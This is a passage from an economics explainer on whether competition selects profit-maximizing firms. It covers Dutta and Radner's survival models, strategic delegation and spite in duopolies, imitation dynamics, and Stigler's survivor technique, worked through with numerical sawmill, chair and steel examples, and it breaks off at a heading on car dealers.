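| $20,000 | $35,600 | 3,700 years |

A workshop with any fixed ceiling eventually fails, but a slightly higher ceiling lets it last much longer at little cost. The owner could even give it a good chance of lasting forever by raising the ceiling very slowly. For example, a ceiling that started at $15,000 and grew with the logarithm of time, reaching about $18,500 after a century and $27,000 after a millennium, would cost roughly 3 per cent of the workshop's value and give it about a four in five chance of never closing.

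That limits how far the result counts against Friedman, who claimed only that surviving firms come close to maximizing returns. An owner who gives up 3 per cent is close by most standards. An owner who pays out a constant $1,000 a year falls much further short. A workshop that starts with $12,900 then has a 92 per cent chance of lasting forever, but its expected discounted payouts are $19,100, less than half the maximum.

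Dutta and Radner also let owners choose among projects with different average earnings and risks. As long as every project carries some risk and extra capital brings diminishing returns, the best policy still has a ceiling and failure is still certain. When the reserve is nearly empty, a profit maximizer picks the project with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance, which is also the choice of an owner who cares only about survival. As the reserve grows, the maximizer accepts more risk, and at the ceiling it picks the project with the highest average earnings, whatever the variance.

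*Optimal dividend policies with random profitability* (Reppen, Rochet and Soner, 2017) lets a firm's average earnings change at random as well. In the paper's model, the most profitable policy includes closing the firm voluntarily in some circumstances. A maximizer may therefore disappear while it still has money.

### Who would fund the others?

Investors might refuse to fund firms that do not maximize profit, so Dutta and Radner added a market in which entrepreneurs compete for funds. The investors put their money wherever it earns the highest expected discounted payout per dollar.

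Suppose a workshop run for maximum profit would return $2 in present value for each dollar invested, but investors can get only $1.50 elsewhere. The entrepreneur has to offer them $1.50 and can do anything with the rest. For example, the entrepreneur could run the workshop exactly as a maximizer would, but give investors three quarters of each payout and leave the last quarter in the firm. When bad luck would have ruined the maximizer, this workshop still has its savings. If it pays out less than it earns on average, it may last forever. The investors lose nothing by backing it, because the savings come from money the entrepreneur could have taken as personal income.

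This works only for firms that are more productive than investors require. A workshop that could return at most $1.50 would have to maximize profit to be funded. Dutta and Radner thought that productivity normally varies enough for some firms to exceed what investors require.

The selection argument would, however, be right about which firms operate if anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit. Entrepreneurs would then compete until they all offered investors $2, and only maximizers would get money. Each of these firms would still fail eventually, and newcomers would have to replace it.

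Any delay in copying restores Dutta and Radner's result, because the early firms differ in productivity. A short delay might leave only a small surplus, but that can be enough. If the entrepreneur could keep 1 per cent of payouts in the workshop, about $20 a year, the savings would reach about $4,200 after 211 years, a maximizer's expected life. With that reserve and payouts of $1,000 a year from then on, the workshop would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting forever.

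### New firms and the very long run

The result also holds when new firms of both kinds arrive every year. The number of maximizers stops growing, because on average it equals the number founded each year multiplied by their expected life. The number of firms that will never fail keeps rising by roughly the same amount each year, so the maximizers' share of all firms keeps shrinking.

This can take thousands of years. Suppose people start 100 workshops a year, of which 99 use the most profitable ceiling and one pays out a constant $1,000. The number of maximizers levels off at about 20,900. The number of workshops that never go bankrupt grows by less than one a year, so it takes more than 22,000 years to catch up.

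Selection would be faster in riskier trades. If the workshops earned an average of $1,000 a year instead of $2,000, the best ceiling would fall only to about $12,500, but a maximizer's expected life would drop from 211 years to 43. Even so, the demand for the product and the methods of making it would probably change many times before selection was complete.

The result is also about the number of firms, but prices depend on how much firms produce. In *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, Dutta and Sundaram (2001) studied a different model, in which agents meet at random. Some aim for the highest expected profit from each encounter, and others for the best chance of surviving it. Those who aimed for survival always made up more than half of the population, but those who aimed for profit always held at least half of the wealth. Either share could approach 100%.

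Owners keep what a firm paid them before it went bankrupt, and they may use the money to start another firm like it. Dutta and Radner assumed that each year brings the same mix of new firms, however rich earlier owners have become. If successful maximizers founded more firms than other people did, the balance could shift back towards maximizers.

They also fixed the earnings available to each firm, so firms do not compete for customers. Their preliminary work on such competition suggested that under it, profit maximizers are not certain to win or to fail.

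### Rescues and takeovers

In the basic model, investors let a workshop close even when its prospects are as good as ever, which is hard to justify. They could put in another $12,900 and own a business worth $40,000, so they should let it close only if raising the money would cost more than $27,100 in fees and other expenses.

Dutta and Radner replied that refinancing may become more expensive each time a firm gets into trouble, until rescuing it is no longer worthwhile. They added that investors may be unable to tell bad luck from bad management, and so may sensibly adopt a rule of dismissing managers after heavy losses. Profit-maximizing managers would then be sure to disappear, whether or not their firms survived. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the certainty of failure depend on how investors treat firms in trouble as well as on how firms manage their reserves.

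Takeovers are a bigger problem for firms that save. Dutta and Radner left them out of the model, though they acknowledged that a manager who accumulates too much money could lose the firm without being in financial trouble. With $12,900 in reserve, the workshop that pays out $1,000 a year is worth $19,100 under its present policy and $40,000 under the most profitable one. If its reserve reaches $50,000, it is worth only $20,000 under its present policy but $77,100 under the most profitable one, because a new owner could withdraw $37,100 at once. A buyer therefore has more to gain from taking over the workshop and ending its policy of saving as that policy makes the workshop safer.

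Dutta and Radner expected high takeover costs to protect such firms and moderate costs to limit their savings without eliminating them. Oprea (2008), in *Free Cash Flow and Takeover Threats*, found some laboratory evidence of this kind of effect. Takeover threats reduced managers' self-dealing in firms with high cash flow, but not in those with low cash flow. An owner who cannot be forced to sell does not face this threat, so the result is most plausible for firms whose owners keep control.

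### Do people choose survival over profit?

Dutta and Radner's conclusion requires some owners to care about survival for its own sake. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) used a game based on Dutta and Radner's model to test whether people do.

Each subject controlled a cash account that rose or fell by a fixed amount five times a second, with rises slightly more likely. Before each period, the subject set a ceiling, and the computer withdrew anything above it. If the account ran out, the subject was bankrupt until the next period. The period could also end at any moment, and any money left in the account was then lost. This gave subjects a reason to withdraw money early, as interest does in the model. They earned 5 cents for each point withdrawn above 30, and nothing for staying solvent.

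Subjects played 40 periods, starting each with 40 points. Under one set of odds, the most profitable ceiling also gave a high chance of surviving until the period ended, and subjects moved close to it with practice. Under another set, the most profitable ceiling was 7 points, but an account with that ceiling survived only 15 per cent of the time, and subjects persistently kept far too much cash.

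According to Oprea's (2014) supplement to the article, ordinary caution about earnings cannot explain this. Money in the account was at risk until the subject withdrew it, so leaving more there made earnings less predictable. A moderately cautious subject should have set a ceiling below 7, and an extremely cautious one should have withdrawn everything at once and gone bankrupt. Subjects seem to have treated the account's survival as a goal in itself, or to have confused it with earning more.

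Oprea then tried to weaken the bias. Twenty-three subjects each applied one ceiling to four accounts for 50 periods, so they got four times as much feedback and at least one account would usually survive. The most profitable ceiling was 10.84. In the last tenth of the periods, the median subject's ceiling was 23, compared with 24.5 among 11 subjects who had only one account. The difference was not statistically significant. By Dutta and Radner's formulas, raising the ceiling from 10.84 to 24.5 increases the chance of survival from about a third to about three quarters and reduces expected withdrawals by roughly 13 per cent.

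In another 159 sets of decisions, each by a different person, subjects could change their ceilings during a period. When the same ceiling was best for survival and profit, they found it, whether it was about 10 or about 22. When different ceilings were best for each, they chose similar ceilings in both cases, well above 22.

These experiments make it more plausible that real owners would sacrifice profit for survival. But the subjects' ceilings were fixed or nearly fixed. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm with any fixed ceiling eventually fails, so hoarding of this kind would only delay failure.

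Survival can also conflict with profit when selection depends on doing better than rivals, the standard Alchian had emphasized. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) had groups of four people compete for shares of a 100-point prize. Each person's share was proportional to the amount they invested. If all four try to maximize their own profit, each invests 18.75 points, receives 25 and gains 6.25. If one person invests 25 instead, that person gains only 5.8 but still does better than the other three, who gain 4.3 each.

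In half of the 24 sessions, a newcomer occasionally replaced the player who had earned least in the latest round. In the other half, the newcomer replaced a player chosen at random. After the first three replacements, average investment was 25.0 points in the first group of sessions, the level that best protects a player from replacement. In the second group it was 27.7, more than was best for either profit or survival. Selection therefore raised average earnings by curbing wasteful investment, but did not bring investment down to the profit-maximizing level.

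## Can a firm gain by committing to a goal other than profit?

Dutta and Radner's firms do not compete for customers, and the firms in Blume and Easley's model take prices as given. In both models, a firm's goal therefore has no effect on what its rivals plan to do. In a market with only a few firms, a firm's goal can have a large effect on its rivals' plans. An owner may earn more by giving a manager a goal other than profit, because rivals then behave differently. Economists call this strategic delegation.

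The idea that a player can gain by committing to a different objective goes back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960. John Vickers applied it to firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas (1987) studied what happens when all the owners in a market use their managers' incentives to make such a commitment.

### Two sawmills

Suppose two sawmills are the only suppliers of planks in a region, and nobody else can enter. A load of planks costs $10 to produce. Each morning the mills decide separately how many loads to cut, and the price per load in dollars is then 100 minus the total number of loads. Economists call this quantity competition, or Cournot competition.

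If the other mill cuts q loads, a mill that cuts x loads earns x(90 − q − x). Its profit is highest when x = (90 − q)/2, so a profit maximizer cuts half a load less for every extra load it expects from its rival. Both mills maximize profit given the other's output only when each cuts 30 loads. The price is then $40, and each mill earns $900 a day.

Now one owner tells the manager to treat each load as costing $22.50 less than its actual $10, which amounts to a bonus for every load sold. The manager's best choice becomes (112.5 − q)/2, and the rival knows this. The first mill cuts 45 loads and its rival cuts 22.5. At a price of $32.50, the first mill earns $1,012.50 and its rival $506.25.

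The first owner gains only because the rival reduces its output. If the rival had stayed at 30 loads, the price would have fallen to $25 and the first mill would have earned $675. No other instruction would do better against a profit-maximizing rival, because a mill that produces x loads earns x(90 − x)/2 after the rival responds, and this is highest when x is 45.

The other owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is a quarter of $90 minus the other's bonus, that is, ($90 − the other's bonus)/4, so both settle on $18. The table shows what one owner earns by offering that bonus or by asking only for profit.

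| | Rival's owner asks for profit | Rival's owner offers an $18 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| This owner asks for profit | $900 | $576 |
| This owner offers an $18 bonus | $1,008 | $648 |

Each owner earns more by offering the bonus, whatever the other does, yet both earn less when both offer it than when neither does. With both bonuses in place, each mill cuts 36 loads and the price falls to $28. As Sklivas found, this outcome is closer to perfect competition, in which each mill would cut 45 loads and sell them at cost. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort incentives less when costs are uncertain, and more when the firms' costs tend to move together.

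An economist can still describe these owners as profit maximizers, since they choose the instruction that earns them the most. Their managers do not maximize profit, and a researcher who interviewed only them would hear about sales rather than profit. Because the owners seek profit and want someone else to pursue another goal, this case does not show that owners who sincerely care about something else will do well.

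### What the commitment requires

The bonus helps the mill only if the rival knows about it or at least expects its effects. If one owner introduced the $22.50 bonus secretly while the rival kept cutting 30 loads, the manager would cut 41.25 loads and the mill would earn about $773 instead of $900. But a rival that sees the mill cutting 45 loads day after day can learn to cut 22.5 without reading the manager's contract.

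The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Once the rival has reduced output to 22.5 loads, the first owner would earn the most, about $1,139, by producing 33.75 loads instead of 45. A rival who expects the owner to cancel the bonus has no reason to reduce output, so being able to change the manager's instructions at any time puts the owner at a disadvantage.

Finally, the firm must be big enough for rivals to notice. One of hundreds of table-making workshops could announce any goal without changing the price of tables or anyone else's output. Free entry would also threaten this gain, because the sawmills earn hundreds of dollars a day only because something keeps newcomers out.

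### When firms compete on price

Aggression worked for the sawmill because its rival retreated. Firms that sell different products and compete on price usually respond to aggression with aggression, since one firm's price cut makes cutting prices more attractive to the other. In that case, an owner does better by committing to compete less aggressively.

For example, suppose two firms make chairs in different styles at a cost of $10 each, and 40 customers a day each buy one chair. At equal prices, each firm sells 20. A firm loses one customer to its rival for every dollar it charges above the rival's price. To maximize profit, a firm should charge the average of $30 and its rival's price, so if both firms maximize profit, they each charge $30 and earn $400 a day.

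If one owner tells the manager to treat the cost of a chair as $15 higher than it is, that firm charges $40. Its rival then raises its price to $35. The first firm sells 15 chairs but earns $450, and the rival sells 25 and earns $625. If both owners choose their instructions this way, each tells the manager to add $20 to the cost. Each firm then charges $50 and earns $800.

The example exaggerates the gain, because its customers buy a chair at any price, but Fershtman and Judd found an effect in the same direction, as did Sklivas. In their models of price competition, owners give managers less credit for extra sales than those sales add to profit, and the outcome moves towards collusion. Whether a firm should commit to aggression or restraint thus depends on how its rivals respond.

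### A stated goal and a real cost

The chair maker's manager acted as if a chair cost $25, but the firm paid only $10. An owner with a costly principle acts on the higher cost and also has to pay it.

Suppose the owner insists on using wood from a well-managed forest, which adds $15 to the cost of every chair. The prices are again $40 and $35, and the firm again sells 15 chairs. But the wood costs it an extra $225, so it earns $225 instead of $450, much less than the $400 it would have earned without the principle. If the wood added only $3 a chair, the firm would charge $32 and its rival $31. Before the extra cost of the wood, the firm would earn $418, which is $18 more than without the principle, but the wood would cost it an extra $57.

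When firms compete on quantity, the rival's response makes the principle more expensive. If one sawmill's principle adds $3 to the cost of each load, that sawmill produces 28 loads and its rival increases output to 31. The sawmill's profit falls by $116, from $900 to $784. The principle's direct cost accounts for $84 of the loss, and the other $32 is mainly due to the rival's expansion.

A principle that costs a firm $50 a day, however much it produces, does not change the firm's most profitable price or output. Rivals therefore have no reason to react, and the firm is $50 a day worse off.

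These sums leave out anything that customers or staff might give in return for the principle. The sawmill can easily afford the principle, since a profit of $784 a day is far above zero. Limited competition leaves it enough profit to cover the cost, but the commitment itself does not earn the money back.

A firm can gain by spending money to make a useful commitment believable. The sawmill owner who offers the $22.50 bonus gains $112.50 a day from it, so the owner would be willing to spend up to that much a day on a contract that the rival can see and the owner cannot cancel.

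### Spite

A sawmill can also end up with more profit than a rival that does not cut its output in response. Suppose two mills are each cutting 30 loads when one raises its output to 45, and the price falls to $25. The profit of the mill that expanded falls by $225 to $675, while the other mill's profit falls by twice as much, to $450.

A firm that forgoes profit reduces its own chance of survival, but if it reduces its rivals' chances by more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behaviour "spiteful" and used it against Friedman's version of the selection argument.

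Cutting 45 loads is the surest way for a sawmill to keep up with its rival. If the rival cuts fewer, the price is above cost, and the mill makes the same profit per load on more loads. If the rival cuts more, the price is below cost, and the mill takes the same loss per load on fewer loads. Either way, it does better than its rival by (45 − q)² dollars, where q is the number of loads the rival cuts. Schaffer had observed that the competitive output has this property in a market with two firms. In *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002) traced the property to the fact that the more all the players do in total, the less any one of them gains by doing more. This is also true of many other games, including contests for a prize and the overuse of a shared resource.

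The effect depends on there being few firms. If n identical mills share this market and all maximize profit, one that switches to the competitive output gives up 1/n² of its profit and costs each rival 1/n of theirs. With ten mills, it loses 1 per cent of its profit and each rival loses 10 per cent. As the number of firms grows, the spiteful firm gives up a smaller share of its profit, but its spite also has less effect. With ten mills, the profit-maximizing output is about 8.2 loads each and the competitive output is 9, so the spiteful firm is hard to distinguish from a maximizer.

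Spite helps a firm only if survival depends on doing better than its direct rivals. Suppose each mill also has fixed costs of $500 a day. When one cuts 45 loads and the other 30, the spiteful mill has $175 left and its rival loses $50, so the rival will eventually close. But the rival could save itself by cutting 22.5 loads, which would leave it with $6.25 a day. And if mills in a hundred separate regions were competing for the same investors, a mill earning $675 before fixed costs would compare poorly with the many earning $900, even though it had beaten its neighbour.

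Strategic delegation and spite can also require opposite changes in price. The chair maker that committed to a price of $40 raised its profit from $400 to $450, but its rival's profit rose to $625. If the less profitable firm had to close, the one that made the commitment would close. If it instead charged $20 while the rival still charged $30, it would earn only $300, but the rival would earn $200 and have to close.

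### Copying the most profitable firm

Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to be doing. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) modeled firms that choose quantities by copying successful rivals and occasionally pick one at random. In the long run, all of them produce the competitive, or Walrasian, output.

For example, suppose both sawmills cut 30 loads and one tries 45. It earns $675 and the other earns $450, so the other copies it, and both then earn nothing. If one tries 30 again, its profit rises to $450. But the other mill, still cutting 45, earns $675, so the first concludes that 45 is better and goes back to it.

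This is adjustment rather than selection, because no firm closes or shrinks. It also partly supports Friedman's practice of treating a few large cigarette companies as if they were perfect competitors. But the sawmills are not maximizing profit. Either could earn $506.25 a day by cutting its output to 22.5 loads, but doesn't because it compares itself with its rival instead of working out what it could earn.

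The result depends on what firms remember. A mill that remembered earning $900 when both cut 30 loads would not consider $675 a success. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer 2001) showed that if imitators remember even one earlier period, any output between the Cournot level and the competitive level can last. For the sawmills, that range is 30 to 45 loads each.

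Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that the slightest difference between firms' costs overturns Vega-Redondo's prediction of competitive output. Suppose one sawmill's loads cost $9.99 each and another's cost $10, and the cheaper mill reduces its output from 45 loads to 44.9. The price rises to $10.10. The cheaper mill earns $4.94, while the other, still cutting 45, earns $4.50. The other mill then copies the reduction, although the cheaper mill earned more because of its lower costs. In theory, such steps can take the firms to any common output some of the time. Yet in their experiments with unequal costs, the competitive output predicted behaviour well.

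Imitation may not keep output competitive for long. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), whose first author is Daniel Friedman, not Milton, had people run firms without knowing how profits depended on output, though they saw everyone's quantities and profits after each period. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 periods, as theories of imitation predict. After 100 periods, behaviour had begun to change, and output kept falling, past the Cournot level and deep into the collusive range. A 50-period experiment would have missed this change. The subjects seem to have stopped copying the most profitable rival and begun to punish and forgive each other.

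### Can selection preserve such goals?

Strategic delegation requires owners who foresee how rivals will react. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed that selection can favour distorted goals even if nobody chooses them for strategic reasons. They distinguish two effects of a distorted goal, which moves the firm away from its own best choice and also changes what its rivals do.

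Near the best choice, the first effect is tiny, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. The second effect is usually not tiny. In the sawmill example, the loss from moving away from 30 loads grows with the square of the bonus, while the gain from the rival's response grows roughly in proportion to the bonus when the bonus is small.

| Bonus per load | Loss if the rival stayed at 30 loads | Gain because the rival cuts back | Profit |
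|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $900 |
| $1 | $0.44 | $10.22 | $909.78 |
| $10 | $44.44 | $122.22 | $977.78 |
| $22.50 | $225 | $337.50 | $1,012.50 |
| $45 | $900 | $900 | $900 |

A manager's mistaken belief that planks sell better than they do could have the same effect as the bonus. Heifetz and colleagues proved that in almost every smooth game of this kind, some amount of almost any type of distortion raises a player's actual payoff. So if players with higher payoffs become more common, the population cannot end up consisting only of payoff maximizers. The proof relies on small changes in behaviour, so it does not cover choices among a few fixed options.

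Their companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), works out where selection leads in a market like that of the sawmills. Many firms with different degrees of overconfidence meet in random pairs, and the more profitable types spread. In the end only one type remains, which overestimates its profit per unit by

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²)

where α is the most that buyers will pay minus the unit cost, and b measures how strongly one firm's output affects the other's price. For the sawmills, α is 90. As b approaches 1, meaning that the two firms' products become identical, the overestimate approaches $18, which is also the bonus that two calculating owners would choose. If b is 0.5, it is about $4.74. If b is zero, the firms do not affect each other and only accurate profit maximizers survive.

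Firms end up cutting 36 loads in this model but 45 in Schaffer's because selection works differently. In this model, a firm succeeds by earning more than the average across many separate pairs, so it gains little by hurting one rival. In both models, the survivors earn less than a population of profit maximizers would.

The theorem is a strong result against the claim that selection must leave only maximizers, but it doesn't support costly principles in general. It shows that some amount of a distortion helps, and that amount may be negative. A sawmill whose manager treated planks as costing $1 more than they do would earn about $890 a day, so selection would work against it. Heifetz and colleagues make the same point about concern for others. Whenever a little altruism raises a player's payoff, a little spite lowers it, and vice versa.

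The main theorem also assumes that players can see each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues found that distortions persisted in the overconfidence example when players saw each other's goals imperfectly or only in some encounters. But in other models, payoff maximization is stable if goals are completely hidden. A firm's rivals then respond only to what they expect of firms in general, so an unusual goal lowers the firm's profit without changing how its rivals behave.

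## Does survival show that a practice is efficient?

In the models described so far, firms' behavior determines which ones survive. Economists have also reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring that the firms that survived were efficient. George Stigler, who had assumed in 1946 that competition removes slack firms, later used this inference to estimate the most efficient size of firm. He called the method the survivor technique in *The Economies of Scale* (Stigler, 1958).

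### The procedure

To judge which firm sizes are efficient, an economist can sort the firms in an industry by size, calculate each size class's share of the industry's output, and repeat the calculation some years later. Classes count as efficient if their share has grown or held steady and inefficient if it has fallen, with a faster fall taken to mean greater inefficiency. Hitchens (1974), in *Competition, Growth and Economies of Scale in the Ironfoundry Industry*, notes that the method works only if firms of different sizes sell in the same market and compete on price.

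Stigler's main example was the American steel industry. The table gives each class's percentage of the country's capacity for making steel ingots.

| Size of company, as a share of national capacity | 1930 | 1938 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 1% to 2.5% | 13.2 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 2.5% to 5% | 10.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 |
| 5% to 10% | 11.2 | 14.0 | 8.1 |
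| 10% to 25% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 16.1 |
| Over 25% | 38.7 | 35.9 | 34.5 |

Stigler concluded that steel companies were efficient if they had between 2.5 and 25 per cent of national capacity. Companies in that range held 35 per cent of capacity in 1930 and 46 per cent in 1951, while smaller companies and the only larger one, US Steel, lost share. Peltzman (1977) points out that the economist Joe Bain, who relied on engineering estimates, also found that a steel firm needed only about 2 per cent of national output to be efficient.

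The upper end of the range is much less secure, because it rests on very few companies. The class from 5 to 10 per cent must have contained two companies in 1930 and only one in 1951, since no other number fits its share. Even a company that fell only from 5.1 to 4.9 per cent would have moved about five points of capacity into the class below. The result also depends on the starting date. Companies with between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of capacity gained share between 1938 and 1951, so an economist who started in 1938 would have called them efficient.

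Market power could also explain US Steel's decline. When the company was formed in 1901, it controlled about 60 per cent of the country's primary steel capacity. A dominant company that restricts output to keep prices high leaves room for rivals to expand, so its share can fall even if its costs are as low as theirs.

### Why economists use it

The best defence of the survivor technique is that the alternatives have serious problems of their own. The obvious alternative is to compare firms' accounts, but a firm's recorded costs can include its monopoly profits. Suppose a newspaper with no local rival earns $2 million a year more than an ordinary return. A buyer who wants a 10 per cent return will pay an extra $20 million for it. Once the new owner counts a return on that $20 million as a cost, the newspaper seems to earn only an ordinary return. The survivor technique avoids this problem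 because it does not use cost figures.

Norton and Norton (1986), in *Economies of Scale and the New Technology of Daily Newspapers*, add that the survivor method avoids having to measure quality, which differs greatly between newspapers. The method also covers everything a firm has to deal with. Stigler's list included strained labour relations, rapid innovation and government regulation, which engineers would probably leave out of an estimate of the cheapest plant.

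Norton and Norton's study is a good example of using survival evidence carefully. In the 1960s and 1970s, newspapers replaced hot-metal typesetting with photographic and computerized methods. Researchers expected the change to help smaller papers, and one estimated that a new paper would need a circulation of only about 75,000 to be efficient, instead of 250,000. Between 1964 and 1981, papers that sold 10,000 to 100,000 copies did gain market share, while those that sold 250,000 to 500,000 lost it. Both changes in the distribution of papers were larger than chance would normally produce.

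To check whether big newspapers had lost share simply because their cities were declining, Norton and Norton compared newspapers within each local market in the 50 largest cities. The smaller newspapers were still more likely to gain share, but so were those that sold more than 500,000 copies, which the new technology does not obviously explain. The evidence is strongest where researchers had predicted which class would grow and why.

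Comparisons of the survivor technique with other methods give mixed results. Rogers, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the technique to large steel mills. His result was consistent with an engineering estimate of 6 million tons a year for the smallest efficient mill. Shepherd (1967), in *What does the survivor technique show about economies of scale?*, compared survivor results with five of Bain's estimates and found only three of them tolerably close. He thought the technique was more reliable in relatively trivial industries.

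### Different measures, different answers

In *Estimation of Optimum Size of Plant by the Survivor Technique* (1961), Saving applied the method to plants in 89 American manufacturing industries. Hitchens reports that Saving's estimates and those of later researchers often disagreed, especially when the later researchers extended the data beyond 1954.

Hitchens's own figures for British iron foundries show how this can happen. Between 1954 and 1971, foundries with 301 to 400 employees became more numerous while smaller and larger ones generally became fewer, which makes 301 to 400 look like the best size. But when Hitchens measured output from 1954 to 1968, foundries of about that size produced a shrinking share, while those with 200 to 299 employees and those with more than 750 gained. When he sorted foundries by capacity instead, those above 10,000 tons did best.

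He concluded that the industry probably had no single best size. Some foundries made one-off castings, while others made long runs of the same part. An engineering study had put the smallest efficient foundry for cylinder blocks at 50,000 tons a year. The technique cannot find the best size when different trades are grouped under one industry name.

Slow adjustment by firms can also distort the results. In *Estimating Optimum Size of Dairy Plants Using Survivor Analysis*, Williams and Gruebele (1975) found that the smallest efficient American cheese plant made 750,000 pounds a year in 1957, 1.5 million in 1963 and 3 million in 1972. But an engineering study suggested that plants making less than about 15 million pounds a year had considerably higher costs. Part of the gap arose because owners had built the older plants when construction was cheap. Those plants could stay open for years, although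 nobody would have built one like them in 1972.

Survival also shows little when almost everyone survives. Williams and Gruebele cite a study of Douglas fir sawmills, according to which the technique is meaningless for 1941 to 1951 because the trade was so profitable that only the completely inept failed. The table-making workshops are in the same position when the price is $50. If no size class's share changes, the technique implies that every size is efficient, which Shepherd counted among its difficulties.

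A practice can also survive by luck, just as some of Borel's coin-tossers stay ahead for a very long time. A statistical test like Norton and Norton's can show that a change is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that efficiency caused it.

### Efficient for whom?

A size class may grow because its firms can charge more, pay less or avoid rules that bind others. Williams and Gruebele mention market power, control over local labour markets, cheap family labour and evasion of the law. None of these means the firm uses less labour or material to make its product.

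Economists disagree about how much of large firms' success comes from market power. Pautler (1982), in *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy*, found no consensus between those who thought concentrated markets often led to monopoly power and those who thought concentration usually resulted from efficiency. Pollock (2005), in *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration*, cites a later review by Scherer and Ross, who tentatively concluded that American manufacturing was considerably more concentrated than economies of scale required. The survivor technique cannot settle this dispute, because a size class of firms would gain market share whether its advantage came from efficiency or market power.

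Government policy can have similar effects. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists high clean-up costs and weak enforcement of environmental rules among the reasons steel firms are slow to leave the industry. A mill that would have to pay to clean up its site may stay open to postpone the bill. In 2025, the world had 640 million tonnes of excess steelmaking capacity, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, yet total capacity had grown for four years in a row.

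Stigler accepted that his measure covered only private efficiency, meaning what is profitable for the firm, which he called the decisive meaning of efficiency "from the viewpoint of the enterprise". Social efficiency also counts everyone else's gains and losses. He acknowledged that it could be very different, because a firm's best size might depend on monopoly power, bad labour practices or discriminatory laws. A firm can therefore be efficient in Stigler's sense because it makes steel more cheaply or because it profits at other people's expense.

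The technique can still be useful despite this limit. *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (Giordano, 2003) defends it for industries that meet its conditions. An investor who wants to know what size of newspaper will prosper can reasonably ignore the costs to others. But a government deciding whether to break up a large company or require a safety measure needs to know about social efficiency.

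### From plant size to ways of running a firm

Economists later applied the same reasoning to how firms are organized. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why so many organizations are run by managers who own little of them and may not look after the owners' money as carefully as their own. They began by claiming that, "absent fiat", the form of organization that survives in an activity is the one that supplies what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. They then looked for the advantage that would explain why these organizations survive, and concluded that it was the separation of the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. In their acknowledgements, they thanked Stigler and "especially" Alchian.

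This is a useful way to find hypotheses. A form that has lasted for centuries in many trades probably has some advantage, and asking what it is may lead to testable predictions. But Fama and Jensen's opening claim is stronger than anything in Alchian's paper, in which survivors only had to do better than their actual rivals. The words "absent fiat" also exclude every case in which laws or subsidies affect who survives.

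In *Economic Darwinism During Recessions*, Klein (2007) objects that economists know little about how selection works in practice, or whether it is fast and precise enough to justify treating survivors as efficient. He also accepts that a firm may close because its assets have become more valuable elsewhere. A profitable workshop might shut because its building would earn more as flats, and it would be a mistake to count that as a failure. Klein still thinks that the survival of particular strategies and structures, as opposed to firms, provides valuable information.

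Survival is better evidence of efficiency when a practice is growing than when it is only common. Stigler's technique at least measures a change. Someone who argues that a practice must be efficient because most firms have it relies on a single observation, and a losing practice can remain common for a long time. Suppose that firms with 90 per cent of an industry's output use a practice, and firms without it grow 2 per cent a year faster. After 50 years, firms with the practice still account for 77 per cent of output, and they continue to produce most of it for another 60 years.

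A practice may also be common because a law requires it, because firms copied it when conditions were different, or because nobody has tried anything else. These explanations are less likely if the practice is spreading while laws, technology and demand stay much the same. Even then, managers may be copying each other to avoid blame, which is adjustment rather than selection. The best evidence would be that firms with the practice keep outgrowing otherwise similar firms without it.

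### A night watchman

Suppose some sawmills each employ a night watchman for $10,000 a year, who reduces the chance of a serious fire from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent. A fire costs the mill $200,000 and its neighbours $1 million. On average, the watchman saves the mill $4,000 a year and the neighbours $20,000. The mill therefore loses $6,000 a year by employing him, although the mill and its neighbours together gain $14,000.

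If mills compete closely and do not have to compensate their neighbours, mills with watchmen will tend to lose business or dismiss the watchmen. An economist using the survivor technique would conclude that mills are more efficient without watchmen, which is true only if the neighbours' losses are left out. If the law made mills pay for all the damage, a watchman would save a mill $24,000 a year, and mills with watchmen could outcompete those without, even though the watchman's wage and the risk of fire had not changed.

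But liability might not be enough. A mill worth $300,000 in total cannot lose more than that, so the watchman would save its owner only $6,000 a year, still less than the wage. Such mills would keep their watchmen only if the law required them to, or if they had to carry insurance priced according to the risk.

Before concluding that watchmen are inefficient because they have disappeared, an observer would need to know:

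- **Whether the mills were really rivals.** If those without watchmen served a region where demand was booming, their growth says little about watchmen.
- **What else differed between them.** The mills without watchmen may have had cheaper timber or more power over prices.
- **Whether the period was long enough to include the harm.** About 74 in 100 mills without a watchman would get through ten years without a serious fire, and each would have saved $100,000 in wages. They would look like the better-run mills even if the law made them liable for all the damage.
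- **Who pays for the harm under the rules in force.** If the neighbours do, the disappearance of watchmen shows only that they did not pay for the mills.

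## Do real markets remove firms that forgo profit?

The survivor technique treats whatever lasts as efficient, so it cannot test the selection argument. To test that argument, researchers have to find firms that are giving up profit and see what happens to them. Some firms give up profit by mistake, and others because their owners want something else. A firm that discovers a mistake gains by correcting it, but an owner who knowingly gives up profit for something else has no reason to stop until the firm is in danger. Competition might therefore lead firms to correct mistakes, but end costly preferences only through selection.

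### Car dealers and their bonuses

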